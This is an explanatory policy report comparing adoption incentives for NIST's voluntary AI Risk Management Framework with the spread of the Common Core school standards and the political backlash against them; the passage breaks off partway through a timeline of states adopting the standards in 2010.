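# Voluntary AI standards spread by incentives and the risk of political backlash

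## Voluntary standards, adoption incentives and the question Common Core raises

A voluntary standard is a published set of practices that no law requires anyone to follow. Governments can encourage its use through adoption incentives, which are benefits for those who follow the standard, such as money, a contract or protection in court. American states adopted the Common Core, a shared set of school standards in English and mathematics, partly in response to such incentives, and within a few years many were repealing or rewriting it under political pressure. Governments can use the same incentives for artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known American AI standard is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes standards and guidance but does not regulate. Common Core raises the question of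 whether rewarding firms and agencies for using such frameworks invites the same backlash.

### From free choice to penalties

The International Trade Centre's *International standards* defines a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that contains rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) gives the American government's definition, which covers products and "related management systems practices", a category that includes AI risk frameworks. This definition excludes codes of ethics and rules of personal conduct.

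A mandate is a legal duty to follow a rule, backed by a penalty. Under world trade law, technical regulations are mandatory and standards are voluntary, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, but the wording of the two can be identical. A voluntary standard becomes binding once a regulator refers to it in a rule, so those who follow one have no guarantee that it will stay optional. The Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" in regulation and procurement instead of government-written standards, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. "Voluntary" in that phrase describes how a standards body works, with an open process, a balance of interests, due process, a route of appeal, and general agreement short of unanimity.

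Between free choice and a mandate lie several intermediate positions, and scholars have sorted them in various ways. Schneider and Ingram, in *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools*, distinguished authority, incentives, capacity-building, appeals to values, and learning. A popular shorthand, "carrots, sticks and sermons", comes from the title of a 1998 book whose typology Olejniczak (2025) calls foundational, while noting that many of the articles citing it never apply it. For voluntary standards the scale looks like this:

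| Position | What the government does | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Publishes or endorses the standard | Nothing |
| Persuasion and help | Recommends the standard, offers training or templates | Nothing directly |
| Conditional grant | Gives public money only to recipients that meet stated conditions | The money |
| Procurement condition | Buys only from suppliers that meet a requirement | The contract |
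| Safe harbour | Gives legal protection to those who follow a named standard, for example a defence in court | The protection |
| Mandate | Imposes a legal duty | A penalty |

The table ranks legal form, not how much pressure companies face. A procurement condition puts little pressure on a software company with thousands of private customers, but a lot on one that sells only to the government. The value of a safe harbour depends on some other law, because a firm with no fear of a lawsuit gains little from a defence against one.

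### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST began with a request for information in 2021, followed by a concept paper that December and two drafts in 2022, each with a public workshop (NIST, 2021). More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, and NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes the framework as non-binding in its policy database entry, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

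Risk, in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), combines how likely an event is with how serious its consequences would be. The agency wants organisations to manage risk so that their AI systems become more trustworthy, and NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists the characteristics it has in mind:

- validity and reliability: the system does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it
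- safety: it does not put people, property or the environment in danger
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events
- accountability and transparency: people can find out about the system, and somebody answers for its results
- explainability and interpretability: users can learn how it reached an output and what that output means
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias under control

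The characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict. NIST (2023) gives the example of a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability, and warns that privacy-protecting techniques can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. The agency does not say how to balance these characteristics. The balance depends on the setting, and the organisation has to justify its choice.

The practical half of the framework has four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. *Govern* covers policies, training and who is responsible for what across the whole organisation. *Map* establishes what a particular system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. *Measure* means testing the system and tracking the risks found during mapping. *Manage* means deciding how to respond to those risks and carrying out the response. NIST stresses that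 the actions are not a checklist, and an organisation may choose only the parts that suit its resources.

Suppose a hospital is considering buying software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under govern, the hospital makes a named executive responsible for the decision, adds the product to its inventory of AI systems and plans for failures of the supplier's service. Under map, staff write down the intended use, the limits of the software's knowledge, and the harm that a missed case or a false alarm would do. They can then make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. If they do, under measure they test the software in conditions close to those on the wards, compare its errors across groups of patients and record any risk they cannot measure. Under manage, they decide whether to switch it on, set up monitoring, and give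 somebody the authority to turn it off.

The hospital has to decide how many missed cases are too many, because NIST does not prescribe a tolerance for risk. Two hospitals could both follow the framework as NIST intended and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. NIST issues no certificate for the AI RMF, so an organisation that claims to follow it is usually vouching for itself.

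### Common Core in brief

The Common Core covers English language arts and mathematics from kindergarten to the end of high school. Two associations, one of state governors and one of the states' chief school officers, coordinated the project in 2009 and published the standards in 2010. The standards describe what pupils should learn and leave the curriculum to states and districts. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Common Core State Standards (inc. Race to the Top) (2009)*, 43 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted them by 2010, with the Obama administration's Race to the Top grant contest as one inducement, and three more states followed in 2011. Advocates of states' rights later attacked what they saw as federal overreach, and some teachers, opponents of standardised testing and critics of the content objected for other reasons. Many states repealed or revised the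 standards, but by 2017 analysts had found few major changes in the revised versions.

### What counts as backlash, and what counts as lasting

Backlash is organised opposition that arises after the adoption of a policy and seeks to reverse it. Its visible signs include repeal bills, lawsuits, campaign groups whose stated aim is reversal, and adopters who withdraw. Criticism, such as a hostile newspaper column, does not count as backlash, nor does slow compliance, such as a bank adopting a framework but taking a long time to implement it.

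Scholars disagree about where to draw this line. Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, defines backlash as "widely noticed resistance" to a policy change or attempted change, whether from voters, protesters or political elites. To trace its history, Patashnik coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic issues that used the word between 1960 and 2019. The most articles appeared in 1964 (171), 1966 (131) and 2017 (102). These counts are a reasonable rough measure of public disputes, but they depend on what one newspaper's journalists chose to call a backlash, and they could easily leave out fights that lobbyists carry on in committee rooms.

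The definition's breadth has also drawn criticism. SoRelle (2025), reviewing Patashnik's later book *Countermobilization*, asked whether it covers ordinary politics, such as patients organising over the cost of their health plans, and suggested keeping the word for reactions to a loss of status. *Conceptualising backlash politics* (Zürn and Alter, 2020) gives a stricter definition, under which backlash politics must aim to restore an earlier state of affairs, use extraordinary goals and tactics, and reach mainstream public debate. *Backlash to Climate Policy* (Patterson, 2023) describes backlash as an abrupt and forceful reaction by a significant number of actors who want a policy reversed, often by means that break with established procedure. *Climate policy backlash*, a more recent review by Patterson and colleagues, advises against restricting the concept at all, because ordinary and extraordinary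 politics can be present at the same time.

For comparing standards, it is more workable to define backlash as an organised effort to reverse a standard. This definition excludes opposition to proposals that never took effect, which Patashnik would include. It does not require extraordinary tactics, so a repeal bill that passes through a legislature in the usual way still counts. It also does not require a particular motive, which is sensible because a public record of a repeal vote does not show whether the legislator felt a loss of status.

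Durability is how far a standard survives over time. In *The durability–flexibility dialectic*, a study of European climate policy, Jordan and Moore found the concept unclear in earlier work and split it into three dimensions. With standards, it helps to look separately at content, name, enforcement and use in practice. A reader can check whether the content has lasted by comparing an old text with a new one, and the name is even easier to check. Enforcement lasts if the tests, grant conditions or legal duties that gave the standard its force are still in place. Use in practice is the hardest to observe, because somebody has to find out what teachers teach or what hospital staff do with the software.

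A standard's content can survive even when its name doesn't, as when a state retitles the Common Core and keeps nearly all of its text. The AI RMF could instead keep its name and lose some of its text, since NIST is revising it under instructions from the White House. A revision is not by itself a sign of failure, since NIST described the framework as a "living document" from the beginning and expected to hold a formal review by 2028. Judging a change requires knowing whether it came from experience with the standard or from a campaign against it.

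### How far the comparison reaches

The main obstacle to the comparison is that the two kinds of standard have different adopters and affect different people. States adopted Common Core, and once a state had done so, teachers in its public schools had little choice about following it. Parents could see the effects in baffling mathematics worksheets. AI frameworks are mainly a matter for firms and agencies, which adopt them to organise their own work. Most of that work consists of inventories, test reports and lines of responsibility, which the public rarely sees. The patient in the imaginary hospital, for example, will probably never read the error rates of the sepsis software.

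This makes a mass revolt against AI frameworks less likely, but it does not make opposition less likely, because the firms that would bear the costs already have lawyers, trade associations and access to legislators. The Center for the Study of Federalism counts the US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable among the active supporters of Common Core, but other people would have to carry out that standard, whereas businesses would have to carry out AI standards themselves. Americans have also often treated education as a power reserved to the states, which gave opponents of federal involvement a ready argument. A guide for private companies does not raise that issue in the same form.

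The standards are more alike in how they work. The governors' association could not compel any state to adopt the Common Core, and NIST cannot compel a firm to use the AI RMF. Both standards focus on results and leave much of the method to the user. In both cases, officials other than the drafters could later attach rewards to adoption, so that refusing meant giving them up. Common Core is therefore better evidence about what happens when a government backs an optional standard than about how a bank or a software company will behave.

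### What the evidence can show

Researchers can use theories of incentives and resistance to decide where to look for backlash, since these theories identify the conditions under which it should arise, but they need other evidence to establish that it did. Public records such as statutes, grant applications and repeal bills are good evidence of who acted and when, but not of why. A governor who signs a repeal may dislike the standard, or may just want to be seen defending the state.

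Surveys give better evidence of motive, though they record only what people told an interviewer at a particular moment. A survey experiment can isolate a cause. If a researcher mentions the federal government to a randomly chosen half of the respondents, any difference between the two halves' answers beyond what chance would produce comes from that mention. But ticking "oppose" takes much less commitment than joining a campaign.

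The most direct evidence on durability comes from follow-up studies, in which researchers return years later to compare texts or observe practice. They can document what remained more easily than they can explain why, because schools and firms change for many reasons at once.

Comparing Common Core with voluntary standards in cybersecurity, green building and consumer privacy guards against a different error, which is to treat Common Core as typical because the revolt against it is famous. Patashnik took a similar precaution. SoRelle reports that the book also examines policies that provoked no countermobilisation, including the savings and loan bailout. Such cases can show that backlash is not automatic, but they are too few, and differ in too many ways, to show how often it occurs.

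Studying AI policy directly avoids relying on an analogy, but the record is short. As of December 2026, the AI RMF is less than four years old. Common Core was about five years old in 2015, when Congress barred the federal government from making funds or waivers conditional on participation in it. If AI frameworks have met little organised resistance so far, that may only be because they are new.

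## Theory: why incentives win adoption and when they provoke resistance

Incentives win adoption by putting those who refuse a standard at a disadvantage. The burden of following the standard remains, and it often falls later on people other than the official or manager who accepted the offer. Much of the theory of backlash concerns this division between those who gain from adoption and those who bear the burden.

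### Six incentives compared

| Incentive | Who decides | Who pays | Who notices | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant contest | Governors or agency heads who apply | Taxpayers, and the adopter for whatever the grant does not cover | Officials at first, later the people whose work changes | The funder, by ending the contest; the adopter, by repealing the standard |
| Relief from an existing penalty | The regulator who offers relief and the official who accepts it | The adopter, and anyone whom the old penalty protected better | Officials and groups that follow the old law | The regulator or the legislature |
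| Procurement condition | Purchasing officials, then suppliers who choose whether to bid | Suppliers, and the government if prices rise | Suppliers and their trade associations | Usually the executive alone |
| Safe harbour | The legislature, then firms that choose whether to qualify | People who suffer harm and recover less | Lawyers and insurers | The legislature; courts can narrow it |
| Duty to disclose which standards one follows | The legislature or a regulator | The firm, usually a modest sum | Customers, investors and journalists who read the statement | The legislature or the regulator |
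| Private funding | The donor and the recipient | The donor, and the recipient once the money runs out | Few people, unless someone publicises the donor | The donor or the recipient |

A grant contest is a conditional grant with a deadline and no guarantee of funding. Applicants often change their policies first and learn later whether they won. Taxpayers in every state fund the prizes, including those in states that lose or never apply.

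Offering relief from an existing penalty as an incentive requires no new money. For instance, a school system that faces sanctions under an old law might escape them by adopting new standards. Such relief is closer to a mandate than a grant is, because the penalty applies to everyone who does nothing.

The executive can usually add a procurement condition without a vote in the legislature, so it can spread a standard quickly, but the next administration can drop the condition just as quickly. A safe harbour is harder to remove because the legislature has to change the law. It costs the government almost nothing, and the people who lose by it are future victims of harm, who cannot organise against it because they do not know who they will be.

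Requiring firms to disclose which standards they follow is itself a mandate, but a narrow one, because a firm may answer that it follows none. The pressure to adopt a standard comes from whoever reads the answer. A firm that falsely claims to follow a standard also runs a legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission has broad authority over deceptive business practices, as Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out in *Taking Standards Seriously*.

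A foundation or company can pay for drafting, training or campaigning without a public vote. Opponents then have no statute to repeal, so their best tactic is to draw attention to the donor.

### A state enters a grant contest

Suppose a state could win $200 million in a national contest (the figures are invented). Adopting the common standards raises its chance of winning from 10 to 30 per cent. Adoption is therefore worth, on average, 20 per cent of $200 million, or $40 million. Hearings and staff time cost $2 million. New textbooks, training and tests to put the standards into practice will cost another $90 million over five years.

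Adoption costs the state $92 million in total for an expected gain of $40 million, so it makes sense only if the state values the standards themselves at more than $52 million. But the application is due this summer, when the state has to count only $2 million of that cost, and most of the remaining $90 million will fall on school districts and later governors. A governor who considers only this year's costs will sign the application because the expected gain is much larger than $2 million.

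If 40 states make the same calculation and 12 of them win, the national government pays those 12 a total of $2.4 billion and gets 40 adoptions. The 28 losing states have formally adopted the standards but receive no grant, and together they face about $2.5 billion in costs. Some will pay because their officials like the standards, while others will postpone the training and keep the old textbooks.

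States adopt standards quickly in a funding contest because the benefit comes before the work of using them. The adoption is often shallow because the contest rewards the decision to adopt instead of that work. The funder could pay in instalments as schools begin to use the standards, which would give winning states a reason to continue. Losing states would still have no such incentive, and fewer states might apply.

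Congress used a milder version of this timing in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It offered to pay states the whole cost, through 2016, of covering people newly eligible for Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people on low incomes. The federal share would then fall gradually to no less than 90 per cent, according to the Supreme Court opinion in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, published by Teaching American History. States knew the later cost in advance, and it was a small part of the total. In the invented contest, the later cost is nearly half the prize for a winner, and a loser bears it without receiving a prize.

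A standard can also become harder to reverse over time, because a state that has bought the books and retrained its teachers would have to pay again to go back. The standard is probably most vulnerable before then, when people can see the costs coming but the state has not yet spent much.

### A firm considers a safe harbour

Another example, also with invented figures, is a firm that sells software for screening job applicants. Each year the firm has a 4 per cent chance of a successful lawsuit costing $20 million, so its expected damages are $800,000. Following an AI risk framework costs $400,000 a year and cuts the chance of a successful lawsuit to 3 per cent. A safe harbour would then defeat half of the remaining suits.

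| The firm's choice | Compliance cost | Expected damages | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the framework | $0 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Follow it, without a safe harbour | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Follow it, with a safe harbour | $400,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Produce only the paperwork, and a court accepts it | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |

Without a safe harbour, the firm saves money by ignoring the framework. With one, complying saves it $100,000 a year. Its expected damages fall by $500,000, of which $200,000 comes from fewer harmful errors. The other $300,000 is money that injured applicants would otherwise have won.

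The last row shows how a safe harbour can also produce shallow adoption. If courts accept written policies as proof of compliance, the firm's cheapest option is to write them and leave the software unchanged. If courts reject them, relying on paperwork alone costs the firm $900,000 a year, and real compliance is again the best choice. The effect of a safe harbour therefore depends heavily on how closely a court or auditor checks what the firm has done.

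If the chance of the same lawsuit were only 1 per cent, the firm's expected damages would be $200,000, so it would not spend $400,000 to reduce them. Some state AI laws offer such defences, but firms may get weaker protection even without a statute. Mueller and Yoo note that following a widely accepted standard may count as evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case, though not conclusive evidence.

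### When an offer becomes coercion

Congress may attach conditions to the money it gives the states, even to pursue goals it could not order them to pursue. The Supreme Court set out the limits in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), reproduced by Teaching American History. Congress had directed the secretary of transportation to withhold 5 per cent of certain highway funds from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued.

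Chief Justice William Rehnquist listed four requirements for conditions on federal spending. The spending must serve the general welfare, and Congress must state the condition clearly enough for a state to know what it is accepting. The condition should bear some relation to the purpose of the money, and it must not violate another part of the Constitution. Rehnquist accepted that an inducement could be large enough to amount to compulsion, but he called the threat to South Dakota's highway funds "relatively mild encouragement". South Dakota had argued that the law's success in changing state drinking ages proved it was coercive, but the Court held that success alone does not make a condition unconstitutional.

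The Court first found a condition coercive in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*) in 2012. The Affordable Care Act allowed the federal government to withdraw all of a state's existing Medicaid money if the state refused to expand the programme. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that South Dakota had risked less than half of one per cent of its budget, whereas a state that refused the Medicaid expansion risked over 10 per cent. He called this "a gun to the head". The Court's narrow remedy let Congress keep offering money for the expansion but barred it from taking existing funding away from states that declined.

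Pasachoff (2013), in *Conditional Spending After NFIB v. Sebelius*, reads Roberts's opinion as a sequence of three questions:

1. Does the condition threaten money for a separate programme, or does it only govern the use of the money to which Congress attached it? If it only governs that money's use, it is not coercive and the inquiry ends.
2. If it does threaten a separate programme, did the states have enough notice of this when they accepted that programme's money?
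3. Would the loss be so large that a state has no real choice?

Four other justices would have gone further and might have found an offer of new money coercive if it was large enough. They were also uneasy that taxpayers in a state that refuses a programme still help pay for it in other states.

Education grants fall well short of the Medicaid figure. Pasachoff calculates that federal money for schools made up an average of 3.1 per cent of state spending in fiscal 2008 and 3.6 per cent in 2009, with a high of 6.8 per cent in Texas. Pasachoff concludes that the major education programmes would survive a challenge, and suggests that *NFIB* would push Congress towards smaller, time-limited grants such as Race to the Top.

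Most incentives for AI standards target firms, which have a weaker claim to this protection. The reasoning in *NFIB* rests on the states' position as sovereign governments, and Pasachoff doubts that courts will extend it to private bodies. A university that loses federal money, for example, can raise tuition or seek donations. Samuel Bagenstos, another law professor, had argued earlier that a stricter test would be hard to confine to states. Private recipients do have some safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions*, which covers both private and governmental recipients, lists clear notice and knowing, voluntary consent among the limits on what the government can demand.

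An offer can pass all these tests and still look coercive to voters. Judges compare budget shares and read the text of the condition, while voters are more likely to ask whether anyone consulted the public and whether the state would have chosen the policy without the money. Voters who dislike the result can also easily see rapid adoption by nearly every state as proof of coercion, although under *Dole* it is not.

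Louisiana's governor, Bobby Jindal, took this suspicion to court in 2014. He sued the federal government, claiming that the Department of Education had illegally used Race to the Top to coerce states into adopting the Common Core. The complaint described "federal economic incentives and duress", PBS reported, although Louisiana had received only a little over $17 million from the contest. Jindal's case also relied on waivers from an older education law, which he said put billions of dollars at risk. In September 2015 Judge Shelly Dick refused to block the standards (Ujifusa, 2015). She wrote that participation in both programmes was voluntary and "not unconstitutionally coercive", as quoted in Biz New Orleans' *Jindal Loses In Attack On Common Core Standards*. Her ruling covered only the legality of the offer, so the standards' opponents could still see it as coercive.

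### Losers who widen the fight

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider gave an influential account of why small disputes turn into large ones. *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957) argues that most conflicts stay private, and that the side that expects to win wants to keep them that way. People who are losing a private fight have a reason to take it to the public or the government. Everyone who joins changes the balance of the conflict, whatever they do.

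Visibility affects who joins a political dispute. Bankers, druggists and government contractors watch the government closely because it uses them to carry out its policies, while most other people pay it less attention. In Schattschneider's example, opponents of public housing pushed for local referendums on individual projects so that more people would notice the policy. Similarly, a supplier that loses an argument with the purchasing office over a procurement condition may take the dispute to legislators as a case of government overreach.

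Large conflicts also absorb small ones. Schattschneider argues that a more intense dispute displaces a weaker one, so people who disagree about a technical matter can end up on the same side of a bigger question. A complaint about when children learn fractions may attract little attention on its own but can become powerful as part of a fight over who controls the schools. An AI inventory requirement could likewise draw little interest until someone connects it to censorship or the power of large technology companies.

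This theory is limited as a forecast because losers often try to widen a conflict and fail, and newcomers may take the other side. Schattschneider, who set out these ideas in a presidential address to the American Political Science Association, acknowledged that a point of view of this kind "is not something that can be proved". The theory is most useful for identifying which groups have a reason to seek allies and where they might look for them.

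### Reforms without supporters, and reforms that create enemies

A standard can also fade without open opposition. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* examined what happened to reforms in six fields, including taxes, airline deregulation and government procurement, after they became law. According to the publisher's summary, the reforms that lasted replaced the old arrangement of interests around a policy with a new political dynamic. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, explains that reforms were hard to sustain because many of them served the general public, had no powerful interest groups behind them, and ran against the incentives of elected officials.

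The natural supporters of a voluntary standard are people who have invested in it, such as auditors who sell certificates, firms that have already paid to comply and want their rivals to do the same, and teachers who have rewritten their lessons. A one-off grant that pays only for the decision to adopt creates few such supporters, so hardly anyone has a reason to defend the standard when the money stops.

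Patashnik's later work concerns policies that create enemies. New Books Network's *Eric M. Patashnik, "Countermobilization"* summarises the causes of backlash as imposing losses, overreaching and challenging arrangements to which people are strongly attached. Patashnik's 2022 essay on backlash also lists concentrated costs, benefits for people whom the public considers undeserving, and a failure to reflect voters' priorities. One example is a federal rule of the 1970s that required new cars not to start until their occupants had fastened their seat belts. Consumers rebelled against the rule, which affected them every time they started their cars.

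Opponents need the means to organise as well as a motive, and they do better with influential allies or when political leaders disagree with one another. Patashnik finds that backlashes usually combine grassroots pressure with encouragement from elites, and are "rarely wholly organic or completely contrived". Close competition between the parties strengthens that encouragement, because politicians out of power gain by attacking whatever the governing party has done.

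Patashnik's two lines of work suggest that a standard can be quietly neglected because it lacks supporters or repealed because it has active opponents. Incentives that win only shallow adoption increase both risks, since they leave the standard with few defenders when people start to bear its costs.

### How policies spread among governments

Researchers usually distinguish four routes of policy diffusion, the process by which one government's choices affect another's. Governments learn from results elsewhere, compete for residents and business, imitate places they admire, or respond to pressure from a higher level of government. An adoption incentive works mainly through the last route, but it can also trigger the others. For example, a state that adopts early may become a model for its neighbours.

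How a policy spreads probably affects how long it lasts. Learning is slow because governments have to wait for results, but a government that has seen a policy work has its own reason to keep it. Imitation and financial pressure work faster but leave a government with less to say in its defense when critics ask why it acted. Opposition can also spread, because legislatures can copy each other's repeal bills and campaigners who win in one state can share their experience with those in the next.

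The routes are hard to tell apart in practice. If 20 states adopt a standard in the same summer, they may be copying one another or all responding to the same application deadline. A researcher who looked only at when and where states adopted the standard could easily mistake a common incentive for imitation.

Firms may also reject a standard that governments support if they have a better alternative. In the late 1980s many governments supported Open Systems Interconnection, a design for computer networks that an international standards body had planned in advance. It lost to the protocols of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers who required working versions before approving a standard. Mueller and Yoo take this as a warning against standardising too early.

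### The case that voluntary standards calm politics

Mueller and Yoo offer the main argument against expecting a backlash. They favour private standards written through open processes that include companies, civil society and technical experts. They argue that firms that help write a standard are more likely to accept it and to go beyond formal compliance. Participation by public-interest groups makes the standard more legitimate to outsiders. Standards bodies can also revise their work without legislation, so they can correct a mistake before it becomes a political cause.

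The possibility of regulation gives firms another reason to make the voluntary standard work, since legislators may impose something stricter if voluntary efforts look inadequate. Mueller and Yoo also expect the public to react against firms that pick a weak standard when a more demanding and more democratic one is available. This anger would come from people who want stricter rules, whereas campaigners against the Common Core wanted the standards gone.

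Voluntary adoption can also build on itself. A company may announce that it follows a safety standard because its employees or customers care, because it hopes its competitors will follow, or because it expects regulation and wants the rules to resemble something it can already do. Backing out then becomes embarrassing. Over several years, the standard's developers can tighten it, outside auditors can begin to check compliance, and legislators can turn tested practices into law. Large firms would have less reason to fight such a law because it would mostly require what they already do.

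This argument is persuasive for companies that help draft the standards, but less so for everyone else. Mueller and Yoo concede that open membership does not give civil society groups the time or money to participate fully. Because consensus does not require unanimity, a group of 15 per cent of the participants in their example could object and still lose, as long as the others had considered its views. They also accept that a standard on algorithmic bias may cost a firm money without any immediate return. Much of their evidence comes from internet standards, which firms had an immediate reason to adopt because a device that ignored them could not connect to the others.

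The Common Core suggests a further limit. State leaders coordinated it, but many of the teachers, students and parents who dealt with the standards had no role in writing them. The equivalent groups for AI frameworks are employees who must carry out the new procedures and people whom the systems screen, score or diagnose.

### Five predictions

These theories lead to five predictions that records, surveys and follow-up studies can test.

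1. Backlash follows costs that the public can see more closely than it follows the form of the incentive. Two standards that spread through similar grants should meet different reactions if one changes children's homework and the other changes a purchasing department's files. Equal opposition to both would count against the prediction.

2. Opposition peaks when the costs arrive, not when officials adopt the standard. Repeal bills should cluster around the first new tests, audits or bills for compliance. If they cluster around a change of governor or president instead, party competition is the better explanation.

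3. Adopters that received little money, or had invested little of their own, abandon a standard more often than those that received or invested a lot. Comparing winners and losers of a grant contest gives a rough test. It cannot settle the question, because states that lost may have been less enthusiastic in the first place.

4. When firms bear most of the costs, they oppose a standard mainly by lobbying for exemptions, delays and weaker wording. Mass protest should be rare unless campaigners tie the standard to a larger conflict. Large public campaigns against an obscure AI framework, with no such link, would be evidence against this.

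5. Standards meet less organised opposition when the people who must carry them out had a real part in writing them. Researchers would have to look at who attended and whose objections changed the text, since a long list of consulted organisations proves little. The prediction fails if standards with broad participation provoke campaigns for reversal as often as comparable standards that a few officials wrote.

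## State records: how Common Core was adopted and who moved against it

The federal government paid for an earlier set of voluntary national school standards in the early 1990s, and the attempt failed. At a 1989 summit in Charlottesville, Virginia, President George H. W. Bush and the state governors agreed to set national goals for schools. Federal agencies then gave grants to scholars, teachers and professional groups to write standards in history, English, science, civics and other subjects. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Common Core’s Uncommon Rise* describes how the history project collapsed. Lynne Cheney had approved its grant as head of the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, but she attacked the 271-page result in the *Wall Street Journal*. She complained that it treated the founding of the Sierra Club as a notable event but not the first meeting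 of Congress. In 1995 the Senate condemned the history standards by 99 votes to 1.

The Senate voted before the standards had spread to schools, so it was rejecting a proposal, not joining a backlash against something states had already adopted. Cheney objected to the content. Nobody had offered states a large reward for using the document, so a voluntary standard can meet national opposition even without a strong incentive behind it.

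For the next decade federal policy left the content of standards to the states. The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, required each state to set its own standards in reading and mathematics, test pupils against them, penalise schools that fell short, and bring every pupil to proficiency by 2014. Some states avoided the penalties by choosing easy tests and low pass marks. Supporters of common standards argued that this problem would disappear if all states used the same ones.

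### Keeping federal officials out of the drafting

State school chiefs began discussing a shared set of standards in November 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *Common Core State Standards and Assessments*. A year later, the governors' and school chiefs' associations and Achieve, a nonprofit that promotes higher standards, published *Benchmarking for Success*, which argued that states had to take the lead. Ballotpedia's *Common Core State Standards Initiative* attributes this emphasis partly to worry about how the public would see federal involvement after the 99–1 vote.

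The drafters also limited the standards to English and mathematics, and they wrote mostly about skills. Hess (2014), in *How the Common Core Went Wrong*, explains that earlier failures had taught supporters to avoid history and not to name the books pupils should read. Hess, an education specialist at the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, is one of the project's more careful critics.

Private donors paid for the work. States were short of money during the recession, and their leaders did not want federal funds because voters had to believe that the states were in charge. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation was the most prominent donor, alongside the Carnegie Corporation, the Hewlett Foundation and others. Gene Wilhoit, then head of the school chiefs' association, told Philanthropy Roundtable that the foundations doubted at first whether states would follow through. The association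 had to make specific promises about how many states would take part and adopt the standards.

Gates money also went to state and local groups campaigning for adoption. McGuinn and Supovitz (2016), in *Parallel Play in the Education Sandbox*, cite a figure of more than $200 million. They sum up the designers' strategy as "national but not federal".

The strategy contained a contradiction from the beginning. *Benchmarking for Success* called for both state leadership and federal incentives, so the designers kept federal officials away from the text of the standards but invited them to help spread it. That distinction mattered a great deal to the designers, but it was hard to explain to a parent who learned about the standards and the federal money at the same time.

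### How the contest rewarded adoption

Congress set aside $4.35 billion for Race to the Top in the economic stimulus law of February 2009. It set broad priorities and left most of the design to the Department of Education, which scored each state's application out of 500 points. States could earn up to 40 points for developing and adopting common standards and up to 10 more for common tests. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Common Core State Standards* gives a maximum of 70 points, probably because it includes points for helping schools make the change.

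The Congressional Research Service sets out the rules that applied to the standards:

1. A state had to belong to a group of states working on common standards. It could earn a high score only if the group included more than half the states in the country.
2. The standards had to be substantially identical across the group. A state could add material of its own, up to 15 per cent of its total standards in the subject. The Common Core's organisers had the same 15 per cent allowance in their definition of adoption.
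3. In the second round, a state received high points for the date of adoption if it had acted by August 2, 2010, and low points if it planned to act later that year. It received none for a plan to adopt after 2010.

None of these rules named the Common Core, but no other group of states was large enough to earn a high score. A state could still compete without adopting the standards, since the 40 points were only 8 per cent of the total, and Nebraska entered twice without ever adopting them.

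Race to the Top gave the winning states large grants. Tennessee received about $500 million in the first round, or 10 per cent of its annual school spending, and Delaware received about $120 million, according to Education Next's *Results of President Obama's Race to the Top*. Ten more winners shared the rest of the original money in August 2010. Seven losing finalists received grants of $17 million to $43 million in December 2011.

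The department could withhold money from winning states that broke their promises. A winner could draw up to 12.5 per cent at once, and the rest only after the department approved its detailed plans. In 2014 the department withheld $9.9 million from Georgia, which had not introduced the performance-based pay system it had promised. The department had no such leverage over states that had changed their standards but won no money.

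The department also gave about $362 million to two groups of states, PARCC and Smarter Balanced, to develop tests. Member states had to adopt common standards by the end of 2011.

### Waivers from No Child Left Behind

By 2011 the 2014 deadline for universal proficiency was close, and Congress had not replaced the law. In September the Obama administration offered to release states from many of its requirements if they met four conditions. One was to have standards that prepared pupils for college and careers. A state could use standards "common to a significant number of States" or ask its public universities to certify that pupils who met its own standards would not need remedial classes.

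Most states met the waiver's standards requirement with the Common Core. Virginia, Texas and Alaska used their own standards instead, and Minnesota did the same for mathematics. By July 2014 the U.S. Department of Education had approved waivers for 43 states.

More than 40 states had adopted the Common Core before the administration announced the waivers, so the waivers cannot have caused the rush to adopt in 2010. They did make leaving harder, because a state that dropped the standards had to find an acceptable substitute or risk a return to the old penalties.

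The waivers also required states to evaluate teachers partly by the growth in their pupils' test scores, a condition that later caused trouble. Race to the Top had rewarded the same policy, giving 58 points for improving the effectiveness of teachers and principals based on performance, more than it gave for common standards. Many teachers therefore faced new standards, new tests and a new evaluation system within a few years.

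### Who adopted, and when

The governors' and school chiefs' associations released the final standards on June 2, 2010. Twenty-three states had adopted them by July 9, according to *State Adoptions of Common Standards Steam Ahead* (Gewertz, *Education Week*, 2010), and 27 had by July 21, according to *Many states embracing common core standards* (eSchool News, 2010).

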